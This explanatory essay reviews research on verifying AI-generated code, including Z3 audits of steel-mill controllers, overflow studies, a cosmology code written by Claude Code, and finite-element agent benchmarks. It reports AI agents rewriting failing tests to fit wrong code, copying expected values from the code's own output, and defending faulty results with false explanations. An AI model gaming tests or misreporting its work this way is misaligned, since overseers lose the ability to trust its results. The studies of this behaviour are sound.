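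Interval analysis can find this error in two steps. Dividing the range 0 to 4095 by 1023 gives 0 to 4.003. Multiplying by 3.3 gives 0 to 13.2 V. If someone has stated that the voltage cannot exceed 3.3 V, the result breaks that limit. The check needs both the stated limit and the right input range:

| Code divides by | Device | Input range given to the analysis | Computed output | Stated limit | Outcome |
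|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1023 | 12-bit | 0 to 4095 | 0 to 13.2 V | 3.3 V | Error found |
| 1023 | 12-bit | 0 to 4095 | 0 to 13.2 V | none | Nothing flagged |
| 1023 | 12-bit | 0 to 1023 | 0 to 3.3 V | 3.3 V | Nothing flagged |
| 4095 | 10-bit | 0 to 1023 | 0 to 0.82 V | 3.3 V | Nothing flagged |

In the third row, the person who set up the analysis made the same assumption as the code. The last row has the opposite mistake, where code written for a 12-bit converter runs on a 10-bit device and every voltage comes out at a quarter of its true value. These voltages are well within the limit, so finding the error takes another requirement, for example that the highest reading must give 3.3 V.

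A runtime check is weaker than the analysis. If the function stops whenever its result exceeds 3.3 V, it detects the 12-bit converter only when the reading is above 1023, which means a true voltage above 0.82 V. At a reading of 500, the function returns 1.61 V instead of 0.40 V and does not stop.

### Asking a solver for a counterexample

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver searches for values that meet a set of logical and arithmetic conditions, and it can often prove that no such values exist. To check a property of a program, a programmer uses the solver to search for values that violate it. For the sensor function, a violation is any whole number from 0 to 4095 that gives a result above 3.3 V. Z3, a solver widely used for checking software, can return 1024. If the search is limited to numbers up to 1023, the solver finds no violation, which proves that the function never exceeds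 3.3 V for those inputs. The proof is valid but doesn't cover the 12-bit device, whose readings go up to 4095.

Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026), in *From Language Models to Control Policies*, used interval analysis and Z3 on programs that control a simulated steel mill. The mill passes a hot slab between rollers several times until it reaches a target thickness. Before each pass, the controller chooses how much to thin the slab, how long to wait and how fast to roll. It receives ten numbers, such as thickness, temperature and rolling force, and a "mask" that lists the actions the mill currently allows.

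Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model that newer ones have since surpassed, wrote the controllers as short Python functions and revised them after seeing their scores in the simulator. The researchers then audited 174 of these functions, which they call heuristics. The audit has five layers:

1. A set of 29 checks inspects the code without running it, for example for divisions that could fail on a zero.
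2. Interval analysis checks that the three outputs stay within their allowed ranges.
3. A catalogue of 11 requirements states what a sensible controller must do.
4. Z3 tries to prove these requirements for every input within the stated ranges.
5. The tool runs each controller on 207 inputs, 200 random ones and seven edge cases, to test the requirements that Z3 could not settle.

Interval analysis played a small part. It takes the current thickness as 5 to 110 mm and the target as 5 to 15 mm, so it calculates the thickness still to be removed as −10 to 105 mm. The negative values never occur in practice, because a slab waiting for its next pass is thicker than its target. For 55 percent of the controllers, the analysis could not confirm that the requested thinning stayed within bounds, and the tool reports this only as a warning.

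The tool translates the Python code into formulas that Z3 can check. To check that a smaller grain size never shortens the waiting time, it translates the controller twice, sets all inputs except grain size equal, and uses Z3 to search for a case where the smaller grain size gives a shorter waiting time. The translator cannot handle array operations or calls to helper functions. If an output depends on either, the tool leaves the requirement to testing.

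| Requirement | Proved | Counterexample found | Deferred to testing | Failed in testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never roll below the target thickness | 174 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Never exceed the mill's limit for one pass | 174 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Never request a negative reduction | 174 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Thicker slab, larger reduction | 0 | 0 | 174 | 13 |
| Smaller grains, longer wait | 98 | 0 | 76 | 0 |
| Higher force, lower speed | 45 | 2 | 127 | 0 |
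| Reduction responds to thickness | 0 | 0 | 174 | 0 |
| Wait responds to temperature or grain size | 0 | 0 | 174 | 26 |
| Speed responds to force or temperature | 0 | 0 | 174 | 92 |
| Small input changes cause no jumps | 0 | 0 | 174 | 2 |

The remaining requirement, that the same inputs always give the same outputs, produced no failures.

The perfect scores in the top three rows are weaker evidence about the controllers than they seem. All 174 controllers calculate the thickness reduction from the mask, and Z3 could not follow that calculation because the mask is an array. Z3 instead proved that any reduction the mask allows is safe. It did not prove that the controllers stay within the mask, which depends on the 207 tests and on the simulator, which enforces the mask before every pass.

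### A safe controller that stops working

The highest-scoring controller passed the audit without an error but then failed to finish 5 of 42 jobs outside the conditions used in the search. In one, it had to roll a 100 mm slab down to 2 mm and got stuck at 5.400015 mm.

The controller's code assumes that the thickness left to remove fits the mill's reduction steps of 0.1 mm. On the last pass, it should remove all of that thickness if the amount is no more than the largest reduction allowed. Because of the 0.1 mm steps, the largest reduction allowed at that point was 3.4 mm. The slab had 3.400015 mm left to remove, so the rule did not apply. Another rule then requested a reduction of 0.5 mm. The simulator ignores reductions below 1 mm, so nothing changed, and the controller repeated the request until time ran out.

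None of the 11 requirements covers this failure, because a controller that does nothing never rolls the slab too thin. Siboni and colleagues propose adding a requirement that the controller request a pass of at least 1 mm whenever at least 1 mm remains and the mill allows a pass of that size. The requirements also leave out the force and torque that the controller's choices produce. On 81 standard jobs, the same controller exceeded the equipment's limits 13 times, compared with 4 for a simple controller written by hand.

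The 2 mm target was also outside the audited range of 5 to 15 mm. Some other controllers crashed when the limit for one pass was 60 mm, which is outside the 20 to 50 mm that the audit had assumed. A proof over the stated ranges does not cover either case.

### Faults in the audit tool

Running the audit on all 174 controllers exposed several faults in the audit tool. Two of them were wrong assumptions about value ranges, the kind of error the tool was meant to find, and they caused 22 false alarms. The tool's test generator made the lists of allowed waiting times and speeds one entry too short, so 11 controllers that read the last entry appeared to violate the safety requirements. It also allowed a waiting time and a speed of zero, which the real mask forbids. As a result, the tool flagged another 11 controllers, which pick the smallest allowed value, for returning values out of range.

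A fault in the Z3 translator was more serious. When the translator could not translate an assignment, it kept the variable's old value and continued. For the highest-scoring controller, the translated reduction was therefore always zero. A constant never decreases, so Z3 "proved" that a thicker slab never gets a smaller reduction. But with a target of 5 mm, this controller requests a reduction of 2.0 mm at a thickness of 7.00 mm and only 0.7 mm at 7.05 mm, again because the remainder does not fit the steps. None of the 207 test inputs exposed the violation either.

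Because of the same fault, Z3 proved that requirement for 63 controllers and found counterexamples for 45 others. After the repair, Z3 could neither prove nor refute it for any of them. In another fault, the formula for waiting times compared a fixed expression with itself instead of with the controller's output, so Z3 proved the waiting-time requirement for all 174 controllers. With the corrected formula, Z3 proves it for 98.

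A false proof is harder to notice than a false alarm, because people usually inspect code that a tool flags but have no reason to inspect code that it reports as proven. Siboni and colleagues conclude that verification tools for generated code need tests of their own. One such test is to give the tool a program that plainly breaks the requirement and see whether the tool still reports a proof. A controller that waits less when the grains are smaller would have exposed the self-comparing formula. A requirement that every program in a large collection passes should also be checked again. The mask explains why every program passed the three safety requirements, but there was no such explanation for the waiting times.

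### How often generated code overflows

The steel controllers came with written input ranges, but a typical request gives none. One result is integer overflow. Programs store most whole numbers in a fixed number of bits, and the largest signed 32-bit number is 2,147,483,647. Adding 1 to it in Java gives −2,147,483,648, and the program continues. C and C++ do not define the result. A Rust program compiled in debug mode stops with an error.

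Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026), in *Unreliable in Practice?*, classified 86,726 generated programs that failed to compile or crashed. Seven models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and the open model GPT-oss 120B, had written them for 1,651 programming-contest problems. All seven are well behind current models. Among the crashes from the standard prompt, three kinds of error involve assumptions about inputs or value ranges:

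| Share of crashes | C | C++ | Java | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric overflow | 4.9% | 3.8% | 5.4% | 44.0% |
| Position outside an array | 51.1% | 60.0% | 45.5% | 28.1% |
| Wrong assumption about the input format | 1.2% | 4.3% | 25.8% | 22.2% |

The models had the same problems to solve in each language, yet the study counted 2,508 overflow crashes in Rust and 62 in C++, probably because Rust checks for overflow and C++ does not. Some of the Rust cases would not be bugs in other languages. Rust's index type cannot hold negative numbers, so counting down past zero is an overflow, while in many C programs it gives an ordinary −1. Even so, the low figures for C, C++ and Java do not show that the code is safe. Input errors follow a similar pattern, because the usual input functions in C and C++ skip unexpected spaces and line breaks, so a wrong assumption about the format gives a wrong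 answer instead of a crash.

Errors with array positions cause the largest share of crashes in every language except Rust. In one Java program, a loop reads the entry two places before position `i` without checking that `i` is at least 2. At `i = 1` it tries to read position −1 and crashes. These percentages are shares of crashes, so they don't show how common such errors are across all programs, and the study leaves out programs that ran but returned wrong answers.

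*The Illusion of Safety* (Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues, 2026) compares overflow in generated and human code. Three open models (Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B) wrote C++ programs for 851 contest tasks. The researchers compiled both these programs and accepted human solutions with tools that report overflows and memory errors during a run. Among all programs that compiled, about 5.1 of every 100 generated programs and 0.7 of every 100 human ones had errors in a category that includes overflows and faulty bit shifts.

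Only 19 percent of those generated programs passed every test, against 75 percent of the human solutions. Among the programs that did pass, however, the generated ones had the lower rate of overflow or memory errors, at 1.8 percent against 3.6 percent for the human ones. Errors that the tests miss therefore seem to be no more common in generated code, though the few generated programs that passed may have been for the easier tasks.

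The researchers also used ESBMC, a tool that turns a C++ program into formulas and lets a solver search for violations, following each loop for a limited number of rounds. Its results disagreed with the checks made during runs. In one Gemma program, it found an overflow in `n - 1` when `n` is −2,147,483,648. The code does read `n` without checking it, but `n` is the length of a list, and the task rules out negative lengths. In another Gemma program, ESBMC followed a loop for ten rounds and reported success, although a counter overflows after more than two billion rounds.

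*Broken by Default* (Blain and Noiseux, 2026) reports a much higher rate. Blain and Noiseux asked seven models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, for 500 pieces of security-sensitive code each, and flagged 87 percent of the answers to requests about integer arithmetic. Their standard example is C code that reserves memory for `n` numbers of four bytes each. If `n` is 1,073,741,825, `4 * n` wraps around to 4 in 32-bit arithmetic, so the program reserves four bytes and then writes more than a billion numbers.

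That calculation assumes that a caller may pass any 32-bit number and that the multiplication happens in 32 bits. On most current computers, C does this multiplication in 64 bits, where the product does not wrap. The researchers founded the company that makes the checking tool. They confirmed six of seven selected findings, not all of which were overflows, by running the code with a harmful input. But the 87 percent is better read as the share of programs that lack protection against extreme inputs than as the share that would fail in use.

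In a smaller experiment with five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Blain and Noiseux gave each model its own flawed programs to review. The models recognised 70 of 89 as vulnerable, so they could often spot problems on review that they had not avoided while writing. But the count covers only flawed programs, so a model that called every program vulnerable would have scored 89 out of 89.

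### A precondition as a promise or a demand

The disagreement over `n` in the Gemma program is about the program's precondition, the condition its inputs must meet for the code to work as intended. When a request says "n is a positive number", it may mean that callers will pass only positive numbers, in which case the code needs no check, or that the code must reject anything else.

Researchers have used the same set of preconditions in both senses. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) added preconditions such as `assert n > 0` to HumanEval, a collection of short Python tasks, and used them to throw out invalid test inputs. It would have been unreasonable to judge a program on those inputs, because the task does not define what should happen. In the extended collection, HumanEval+, *Beyond Postconditions* (2025) counts 92 of 164 tasks with preconditions that go beyond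 the type of the input.

*Do Large Language Models Respect Contracts?* (Lim, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) introduces PACT, a benchmark that tests whether programs enforce these preconditions. It gives each program inputs that break a precondition, and the program passes only if it raises an error. For a function whose radius and height must both be positive, a test might use a radius of −2.5 and a height of 5. A solver constructs the inputs so that each breaks only the intended conditions.

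Four small open models wrote code from two kinds of prompt. One described the preconditions in ordinary language. The other added one example of a forbidden input for each precondition. The table gives the share of preconditions that the code enforced, on HumanEval+ and on a similar collection, MBPP+:

| Model | HumanEval+, description only | HumanEval+, with examples | MBPP+, description only | MBPP+, with examples |
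|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 25% | 91% | 58% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (14B version) | 44% | 79% | 64% | 87% |
| Qwen3 14B | 28% | 88% | 71% | 95% |
| Phi-4 Reasoning Plus | 53% | 70% | 67% | 75% |

Lim and colleagues see the low scores as a failure to follow the specification. The models may instead have treated the description as a guarantee that inputs would be valid, which was its role in HumanEval+. An example of an input to reject makes clear that the user wants a check. Some of the improvement may also come from the examples resembling the tests, since the same method generates both.

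With the extra checks, the share of programs that were correct on valid inputs fell by up to five percentage points in six of the eight comparisons and barely changed in the other two. Anyone who wants a function to reject bad input should therefore say so in the request, give an example, and then test the function again on valid inputs.

### A proof is only as good as its specification

Preconditions describe what may go into a program, and postconditions describe what must come out. Either can be incomplete. *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (2026) describes a sorting function whose only postcondition is that the output has the same length as the input, so a program that sorts in the wrong order satisfies it. An incomplete precondition leads instead to false bug reports, as with the negative list length.

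Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-PROOF*, studied this problem on 500 real bug reports from Python projects. For each report, their benchmark provides a formal specification, a corrected implementation and a proof that the implementation meets the specification. One report concerns a plotting library that cut off part of a histogram. The specification requires that the plot's bounding box contain every point and that each side of the box touch at least one point. The second requirement is needed because an implementation that always drew an enormous box would meet the first.

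The benchmark's specifications had to pass several tests. The original faulty code must fail verification, and so must most copies of the corrected code that have had one small error deliberately added. AI auditors then look for correct behaviour that the specification rejects and try to write wrong code that it accepts. The same tests would have helped the audit tool for the steel controllers.

The researchers tested Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model from Anthropic, on the 500 reports. Without a specification, 85.0 percent of its fixes passed the hidden tests. An AI auditor then wrote new tests to distinguish each passing fix from the human one. Almost a third of the passing fixes failed these tests, leaving 58.2 percent of the 500. Some of the fixes that failed may still be legitimate, since a bug report can leave open what should happen on an unusual input.

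Asking the model to write its own specification and verify its code against that specification did not help. Depending on the verification software, 83.8 to 85.6 percent of the fixes passed the hidden tests. Giving the model the benchmark's specification instead raised the rate to between 94.0 and 96.2 percent. Part of that gain came from the model learning which functions to change, but that information alone raised the rate only to 88.2 percent.

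In a separate audit, three AI auditors judged each specification the model wrote, and on average 56 percent met all five criteria. Only about 3 percent had a precondition that excluded inputs the code should handle, the mistake that hid the sensor error in the third row of the voltage table. By far the most common fault, found in 42.5 percent, was leaving out part of what the bug report asked for. An implementation can fully satisfy such a specification and still not fix the bug. The steel controllers' catalogue has the same fault, because it forbids rolling too thin but never requires the job to be finished.

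Ma and colleagues also compared the audit's verdicts with the hidden tests. The specifications failed the audit in 92.3 percent of the cases where the model's fix failed the tests, and in 50.5 percent of the cases where it passed. It follows that about 97 percent of the fixes with a sound specification passed the tests, compared with roughly 75 percent of the others. A poor specification is therefore weak evidence that the code is wrong, but a proof that the code meets it gives little assurance.

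## A cosmology program: wrong formulas that passed the model's own tests

A test compares a program's output with an expected value, so it is only as good as the source of that value. When a model writes both the program and its tests, the expected value can come from the program itself. Baker, Liu and Mishra-Sharma (2026) describe in *spectroxide* how this happened in a physics program of about 12,000 lines. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote the whole program in 2026 while the three physicists supervised. It used Claude Opus 4.6 at first and Opus 4.7 later. Anthropic has since released stronger models.

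The program, spectroxide, computes distortions in the spectrum of the cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the hot early universe. This spectrum is almost exactly that of a black body at a single temperature, but any process that released energy or photons early on, such as the decay of unknown particles, would have distorted it slightly. Spectroxide calculates the size and shape of the distortion by following how electrons scattered, emitted and absorbed the photons from the early universe until today.

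No fully open-source program of this kind existed, so Claude worked from published papers. It wrote the first version in about 21 hours of active time over two days, with little human input beyond the goal and some key references. In the second of four sessions, it audited its own code and found and fixed several errors, including a coefficient with the wrong dimensions. That version had 5,600 lines and 101 tests. Over about three weeks of closer collaboration that followed, the physicists chose what to add and compared plots of the results with published figures, but they rarely read the code. The test suite had grown to about 400 tests by the April 2026 preprint from Baker and colleagues, and to more than 950 by publication in December.

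Baker and colleagues describe five physics bugs in code that passed its full test suite. Two are especially clear examples of errors that tests and dimension checks can miss.

### Radiation 100 billion times too weak

The first bug was in the formula for Bremsstrahlung, the radiation an electron emits when an ion deflects it. If the electrons and the radiation have the same temperature, the solver's equation for this process is:

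∂n/∂τ = (K/x³) × [1 − n(eˣ − 1)]

Here n is the average number of photons in each quantum state, τ is time measured by how many times a typical photon has scattered, and x is the photon's energy divided by the thermal energy of the radiation. All three are pure numbers, so the emission coefficient K must be one too. The published formula for K multiplies the cube of a length by the number of ions per unit volume and several dimensionless factors, so the units cancel as required.

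Claude's version also divided by the density of electrons. That adds another 3 to the exponent, so K came out in cubic metres and Bremsstrahlung was weaker by a factor of about 10¹¹. A dimension check would have caught this, either on paper or with the dimension-aware types described earlier. The size of the error is also suspicious because it depends on the units. A density per cubic metre is a million times larger than the same density per cubic centimetre, so changing the unit would have changed a coefficient that should have no unit.

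The extra division probably came from doing a correct step twice. The rate of Bremsstrahlung per second is proportional to the density of electrons times the density of ions. Converting that rate from seconds to τ means dividing by the electron density, because photons scatter more often when there are more electrons. The published formula already includes that division.

375 tests failed to catch the bug. When energy enters as heat, double Compton emission produces most of the new photons, so the results barely depended on Bremsstrahlung. Some tests did depend on it, but Claude had taken all their expected values from the program's own output. The physicists found the error only when they simulated adding photons at a single frequency and compared the results with a published study.

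Comparing the program's output with one independent value would have exposed the error. At a redshift of about 10,000, when distances in the universe were about 10,000 times smaller than today, the optical depth for Bremsstrahlung absorption at x = 0.001 should be about 24. With a coefficient 10¹¹ times too small, the program would have returned roughly 2 × 10⁻¹⁰.

### Tests that copy the code's output

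The stopping-distance function can show how such a test works. Suppose the model forgets the factor of 2 in the formula, runs the function and records the result as the expected value:

```python
def stopping_distance(v):
    return v**2 / (0.7 * 9.81)      # factor of 2 missing

def test_stopping_distance():
    assert round(stopping_distance(27.8), 1) == 112.5
```

The test passes, although the correct braking distance is 56 m. Tests like this can show whether a later edit changes the results, but they rest on an unstated assumption that the code was right when somebody recorded its output. If a programmer later restores the missing 2, the test fails, making the correction look like a mistake. Baker and colleagues also noticed that Claude tended to change failing tests to fit the code.

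Even a large number of such tests adds little protection. Deliberately breaking the formula can show this. Doubling the Bremsstrahlung coefficient in spectroxide would hardly have changed the computed spectra, because the process was already negligible in the code. That would have been a warning, since Bremsstrahlung should dominate photon creation at redshifts below about 100,000.

There is also controlled evidence that faulty code leads models to write faulty tests. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, used 318 Java methods from real projects, each in a buggy and a corrected version. Eleven models from 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, wrote tests from one version or the other. A test counted as "misguided" if it passed on the buggy version and failed on the corrected one. An earlier study had counted every test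 that passed on the buggy version, but most of those also pass on the corrected code, because a bug usually affects only some inputs.

Models given the buggy code wrote more misguided tests and fewer tests that exposed the bug. For example, one method should report whether two pieces of text have the same contents. The buggy version returned false when two different types of object held the same text, and a model given this code wrote a test requiring that result.

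Zhao and colleagues then had the model describe in words what the method was meant to do, and gave it only this description when asking for tests. This reduced the number of misguided tests and exposed more bugs. The code had to be left out, because adding the description next to it did not help much. On correct code, this approach caused about as many false alarms as the usual one.

This remedy requires the model to work out the intention from the faulty code and its surroundings. That is fairly easy for a method called `equals`. A function called `bremsstrahlung_coefficient` also has a clear purpose, but its name doesn't give the formula, which the model would have to know or look up.

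### A cooling term that cancels itself

The fifth bug in spectroxide concerned the electrons' temperature. The expansion of the universe cools matter faster than radiation. Without contact, the electrons' temperature would fall as (1 + z)² and the radiation's as 1 + z, where z is the redshift. Scattering keeps the two temperatures almost equal, but the electrons stay slightly cooler and draw a little energy from the radiation. Even if nothing else releases energy, this leaves a small distortion, measured by a parameter called μ, of about −3 × 10⁻⁹.

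The solver tracks ρ, the electron temperature divided by the radiation temperature. For an undistorted spectrum with no added energy, and leaving out a small term for emission and absorption, the correct equation is:

dρ/dτ′ = (1 − ρ) − Λρ

The first term is the effect of scattering, which pulls ρ towards 1. The second is cooling by expansion. Λ is a pure number that compares the speed of the expansion with the speed at which scattering evens out the temperatures, and τ′ is time measured on the scale of that evening-out. In the early universe Λ is tiny, and ρ quickly settles where the two terms balance:

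1 − ρ = Λρ, so ρ = 1/(1 + Λ)

The result is slightly below 1, as it should be. Claude had written −Λ(ρ − 1) in place of −Λρ, which changes the balance to:

1 − ρ = Λ(ρ − 1), so ρ(1 + Λ) = 1 + Λ, and ρ = 1

The factor 1 + Λ cancels, so the cooling disappears from the model and the electrons have exactly the same temperature as the radiation, however fast the universe expands.

Expansion lowers ρ even when the two temperatures are equal. At ρ = 1, the correct cooling term is −Λ, but Claude's is zero. The wrong term looks reasonable because it has the usual form for a process that moves a quantity towards equilibrium, as many physical processes do.

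Dimensional analysis cannot find this error, because ρ, Λ and 1 are all pure numbers, so subtracting 1 from ρ is always allowed. The tests missed it because its effect was too small. They typically added energy equal to about 10⁻⁵ of the radiation's total, which can produce a μ of about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵. The missing distortion is almost 5,000 times smaller, so a test would have needed a tolerance of about 0.02 percent to detect it.

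Two other kinds of test could have worked. One is to add no energy and check that μ comes out at about −3 × 10⁻⁹ instead of zero. The other is to test the electron temperature directly where the effect is large. Late in the universe's history, scattering becomes too weak to keep the temperatures equal, so ρ should fall in proportion to 1 + z, but with the wrong term it stays at 1.

In the end, the physicists found the bug without running anything. Claude had also drafted the paper, and when they reviewed the appendix, they saw that the equation for the electron temperature made no sense. They had not read the solver line by line, so this was the first time they had looked at the formula. (The multiphysics case below turns reading the equations off the code into a systematic check.)

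### The other three bugs

In the second bug, the absorption formula lacked the factor that makes emission and absorption cancel in equilibrium, so at a redshift of one million the ratio of μ to the added energy came out at 0.66 instead of about 1.16. In the third, Claude corrected small energy losses after each time step by adding a spectral shape with no physical justification, and these corrections built up into a false distortion over hundreds of steps. In the fourth, the program returned the energy of absorbed low-frequency photons to the spectrum as a change of temperature, when that energy should have heated the electrons first.

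The third error comes closest to filling a gap, since Claude needed some correction and picked one. The other four are factual errors. Only the first gives a formula the wrong dimensions. The fourth conserves energy, so it passes a test of energy conservation although the shape of the spectrum is wrong. The second would fail an equilibrium test. For a black-body spectrum, where n = 1/(eˣ − 1), the correct bracket in the Bremsstrahlung equation is exactly zero, while Claude's version, 1 − n, generally is not.

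### Plausible explanations and missed errors

When the physicists questioned a result, Claude often defended it. It explained the missing Bremsstrahlung by claiming that double Compton emission dominates at all redshifts, which is false, though it accurately described what the faulty program computed. It attributed the low μ in the second bug to unusually efficient thermalization, the process that smooths distortions away. In both cases the physicists had to insist on a separate check, such as dimensional analysis or an equilibrium condition, before Claude gave up its explanation.

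Baker and colleagues consider this the most dangerous failure for scientific work, because it discourages people from looking further. Vague complaints that a spectrum looked wrong did not help Claude find the bug, but it worked efficiently when given a concrete target. Once the physicists told it that double Compton emission should be about 17 times as strong as Bremsstrahlung at a redshift of one million, not 10¹¹ times, it could trace the bug quickly.

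They also set up separate agents, including OpenAI's Codex, to review the code. These agents had no record of the earlier work, so they had no explanations to defend. The researchers got the best results by telling the agents that somebody else had written the code and asking for a critical rebuttal. Models tend to agree with the user, and here agreeing meant finding faults. The agents found real problems, such as a mismatch between two ways of calculating an energy integral, but they also raised false alarms that a physicist had to sort out.

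The electron temperature shows the limits of this approach. After Claude had fixed the fifth bug, the physicists asked review agents to check that part of the code, and the agents reported no remaining problems. The results then differed from tables produced by CosmoTherm, an established program for the same calculation, but Claude dismissed the discrepancy as expected. Claude traced it to a second bug, a missing normalization factor in the same cooling term, only after a physicist checked how the electron temperature changed over time.

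During peer review, a referee independently reviewed the program with a language model and found two more defects. One was an example in the documentation that did not work. The other was in a Python copy of a function whose main version is in Rust, the language of the solver. An earlier audit had corrected the Rust version but not the Python copy. The team then added tests that compare the two versions at several hundred points, and the first run revealed five more differences. Such tests are good at finding a correction made in only one version, but they cannot find an error that both versions share.

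### Recommendations from a single project

Baker and colleagues mainly recommend taking expected values from analytic limits, published results or established programs, and never from the code under test. Contributors to spectroxide must now list the independent source of each test value. For new physics with no published results, Baker and colleagues suggest using exact laws such as energy conservation, special cases that reduce to a problem already solved, and dimensional analysis. They also recommend checking dimensions before looking at any numbers. Claude usually did this correctly when asked, and they report that bugs became noticeably rarer and less severe once they required it.

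They also advise keeping a written record of conventions and having a person review it from time to time, because without the record Claude went back to wrong assumptions between sessions. Their file eventually ran to several hundred lines, and some early entries turned out to be wrong.

One project is enough to show that code can pass 375 tests despite an error of eleven orders of magnitude, and to explain how. But it cannot show how often such errors occur or whether another model would have made them. The physicists changed several working practices during the project and did not run a comparison without them, so we don't know which precautions helped. The five bugs are only the ones that somebody eventually found, and there is no way to count any others. Outsiders also cannot check every detail, because Claude Code automatically deleted its session logs after 30 days. The account of the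 original development relies on notes and about 500 saved versions of the code.

### Finite element programs that agents wrongly approved

In a larger study from November 2026, *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune gave models 17 programming tasks on the finite element method, covering problems such as the bending of plates and the vibration of solid structures. The specifications fixed the inputs, outputs and numerical methods, so the models had fewer gaps to fill than in a typical request. A separate evaluation compared each program's results with those of a reference program.

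Six models attempted every task five times in each of three set-ups. In the single-pass set-up, the model wrote the program in one go and could not run it. SimpleAgent, a minimal agent built for the study, let the model run Python code and revise its program before submitting it. OpenHands, a general-purpose coding agent, added file editing, a command line and internet access. The table gives the share of attempts that produced a correct program:

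| Model | Single pass | SimpleAgent | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 78.8% | 85.9% | 84.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.2% | 75.3% | 82.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 62.4% | 72.9% | 52.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 57.6% | 60.0% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 54.1% | 57.6% | 56.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 32.9% | 65.9% | 44.7% |

Running the code helped every model in SimpleAgent, though some only slightly. OpenHands did worse partly because 83 of its 510 attempts ran out of tokens or time, compared with nine for SimpleAgent.

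The models were also inconsistent. Hamdi and colleagues estimated the chance that three attempts at the same task would all succeed. If a model solves a task in three out of five attempts, only one of the ten possible groups of three attempts is all successes, so the estimate is 10 percent, even though every group contains at least one success. Claude Opus 5 in OpenHands scored highest of the six models on this measure, at 78.8 percent.

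The agents submitted 926 programs in all, and 249 of them (27 percent) were wrong. None of the 249 cases lacked testing altogether. In each one the agent had run some checks and then submitted an incorrect program. Three language models classified what had gone wrong with the checks, and a fourth decided the cases on which they disagreed. A case could belong to several categories:

| Problem with the agent's checks | Cases | Share | Example |
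|---|---|---|---|
| Too few situations tested | 182 | 73.1% | GPT-5.6 Sol tested a 3D solver only on a perfect cube, and it failed on a distorted mesh |
| Only general properties tested | 175 | 70.3% | GLM-5.2 took properties such as a symmetric matrix as proof that the solver was correct |
| Tests shared the program's error | 71 | 28.5% | Kimi K3 misread a material parameter in both the program and the expected results |
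| Test changed to fit the program | 30 | 12.0% | Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected stress with one that matched its wrong output |
| Program changed after testing | 15 | 6.0% | GPT-5.6 Luna edited a formula after the last test and introduced an impossible negative value |
| Tolerance too loose | 11 | 4.4% | GPT-5.6 Luna allowed an error larger than the expected movement, so zero would have passed |

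The bugs in spectroxide fit these categories well. The tests for Bremsstrahlung contained the same error as the program. The tests for the electron temperature covered too few situations, because they always added far more energy than the missing effect involved. The fourth bug would have passed a test of energy conservation, which checks only a general property.

Stronger models also make shared errors, which occurred in seven of Claude Opus 5's 19 wrong submissions. Kimi K3 misread a parameter, and testing cannot expose this kind of unstated assumption when the same model interprets the specification for both the code and the tests.

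The percentages are approximate, because the three judging models gave identical classifications in only 104 of the 249 cases. The study did not classify the checks used for correct submissions. Many of those programs may have had equally narrow tests, so the study does not show that narrow testing causes failures.

### Separate agents for coding and testing

In this study, models that wrote correct programs did not always write good tests. Claude Fable 5.1 produced the highest share of correct programs in a single pass (87.1 percent), but only 49.9 percent of its tests accepted the correct program and rejected the deliberately faulty ones. GPT-6 Astra scored 82.4 percent on programs and 82.6 percent on tests.

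Hamdi and colleagues therefore tried having one of these models write the program and the other test it. The tester could read the specification and run a compiled version of the program. It could not see the coder's conversation or the source code, so it could not copy expected values from the code. It wrote its own tests, kept them for later versions and sent the coder written feedback with the names of the failed tests. Only the tester could approve a submission, which prevented the coder from making a last untested change.

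| Set-up | Correct programs | Chance that three attempts all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, single pass | 82.4% | 68.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, single pass | 87.1% | 79.4% |
| Fable writes, Astra tests | 88.2% | 84.7% |
| Astra writes, Fable tests | 92.9% | 88.8% |

In one attempt, Fable wrote a program to model how a rubber-like material stretches, and its results matched an exact solution for uniform deformation to about 11 decimal places. Astra tested the program with other loads and meshes, and it failed seven of 15 tests. After Astra's feedback, Fable corrected one calculation, which left four failures. Astra then shifted the object's whole boundary by the same distance, which should shift every interior point equally. A wrong derivative, which had not affected Fable's original check, put one interior point in the wrong place. The third version passed the independent evaluation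 and all of Astra's tests, which by then numbered 27.

The study does not establish how much of the improvement comes from separating the roles. Neither Fable nor Astra worked alone as an agent, so the study compares against programs the models wrote in a single pass and could not run. Some of the improvement may come from being able to run and revise the code. A fair comparison would give a single agent the same tools and budget.

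Sixteen of the 170 submissions from the two pairs were still wrong, and 15 of those came from two tasks. Both required the model to write the formulas for the Specht element, an uncommon triangular element, without help. The 15 models in the wider study solved the task on these formulas in four of 75 single-pass attempts. A second model is probably less useful as a tester when it can't produce the right answer either.

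### Errors inherited from a source paper

A tester that works from a specification also depends on the specification being right. In scientific programming, the specification is often a published paper, and papers leave things out. Bhave, Simon and colleagues (2026) report an example from Idaho National Laboratory in *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability*. Their program TMAP8 simulates how tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen used as fusion fuel, moves through materials. They had Claude Code, again with Opus 4.6, add a published model of how a ceramic releases tritium as it heats up.

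Neutrons damage the ceramic, and the resulting defects trap tritium. Heating gradually removes the defects. The amount of trapped tritium, C, should therefore follow an equation with three terms:

∂C/∂t = (newly trapped) − (escaped from traps) − kC

Here k is the rate at which defects disappear. The last term represents tritium freed when its trap disappears. Claude left this term out, following an omission or ambiguity in the source paper. The program therefore kept counting tritium as trapped after its trap had disappeared, and overestimated the amount of trapped tritium.

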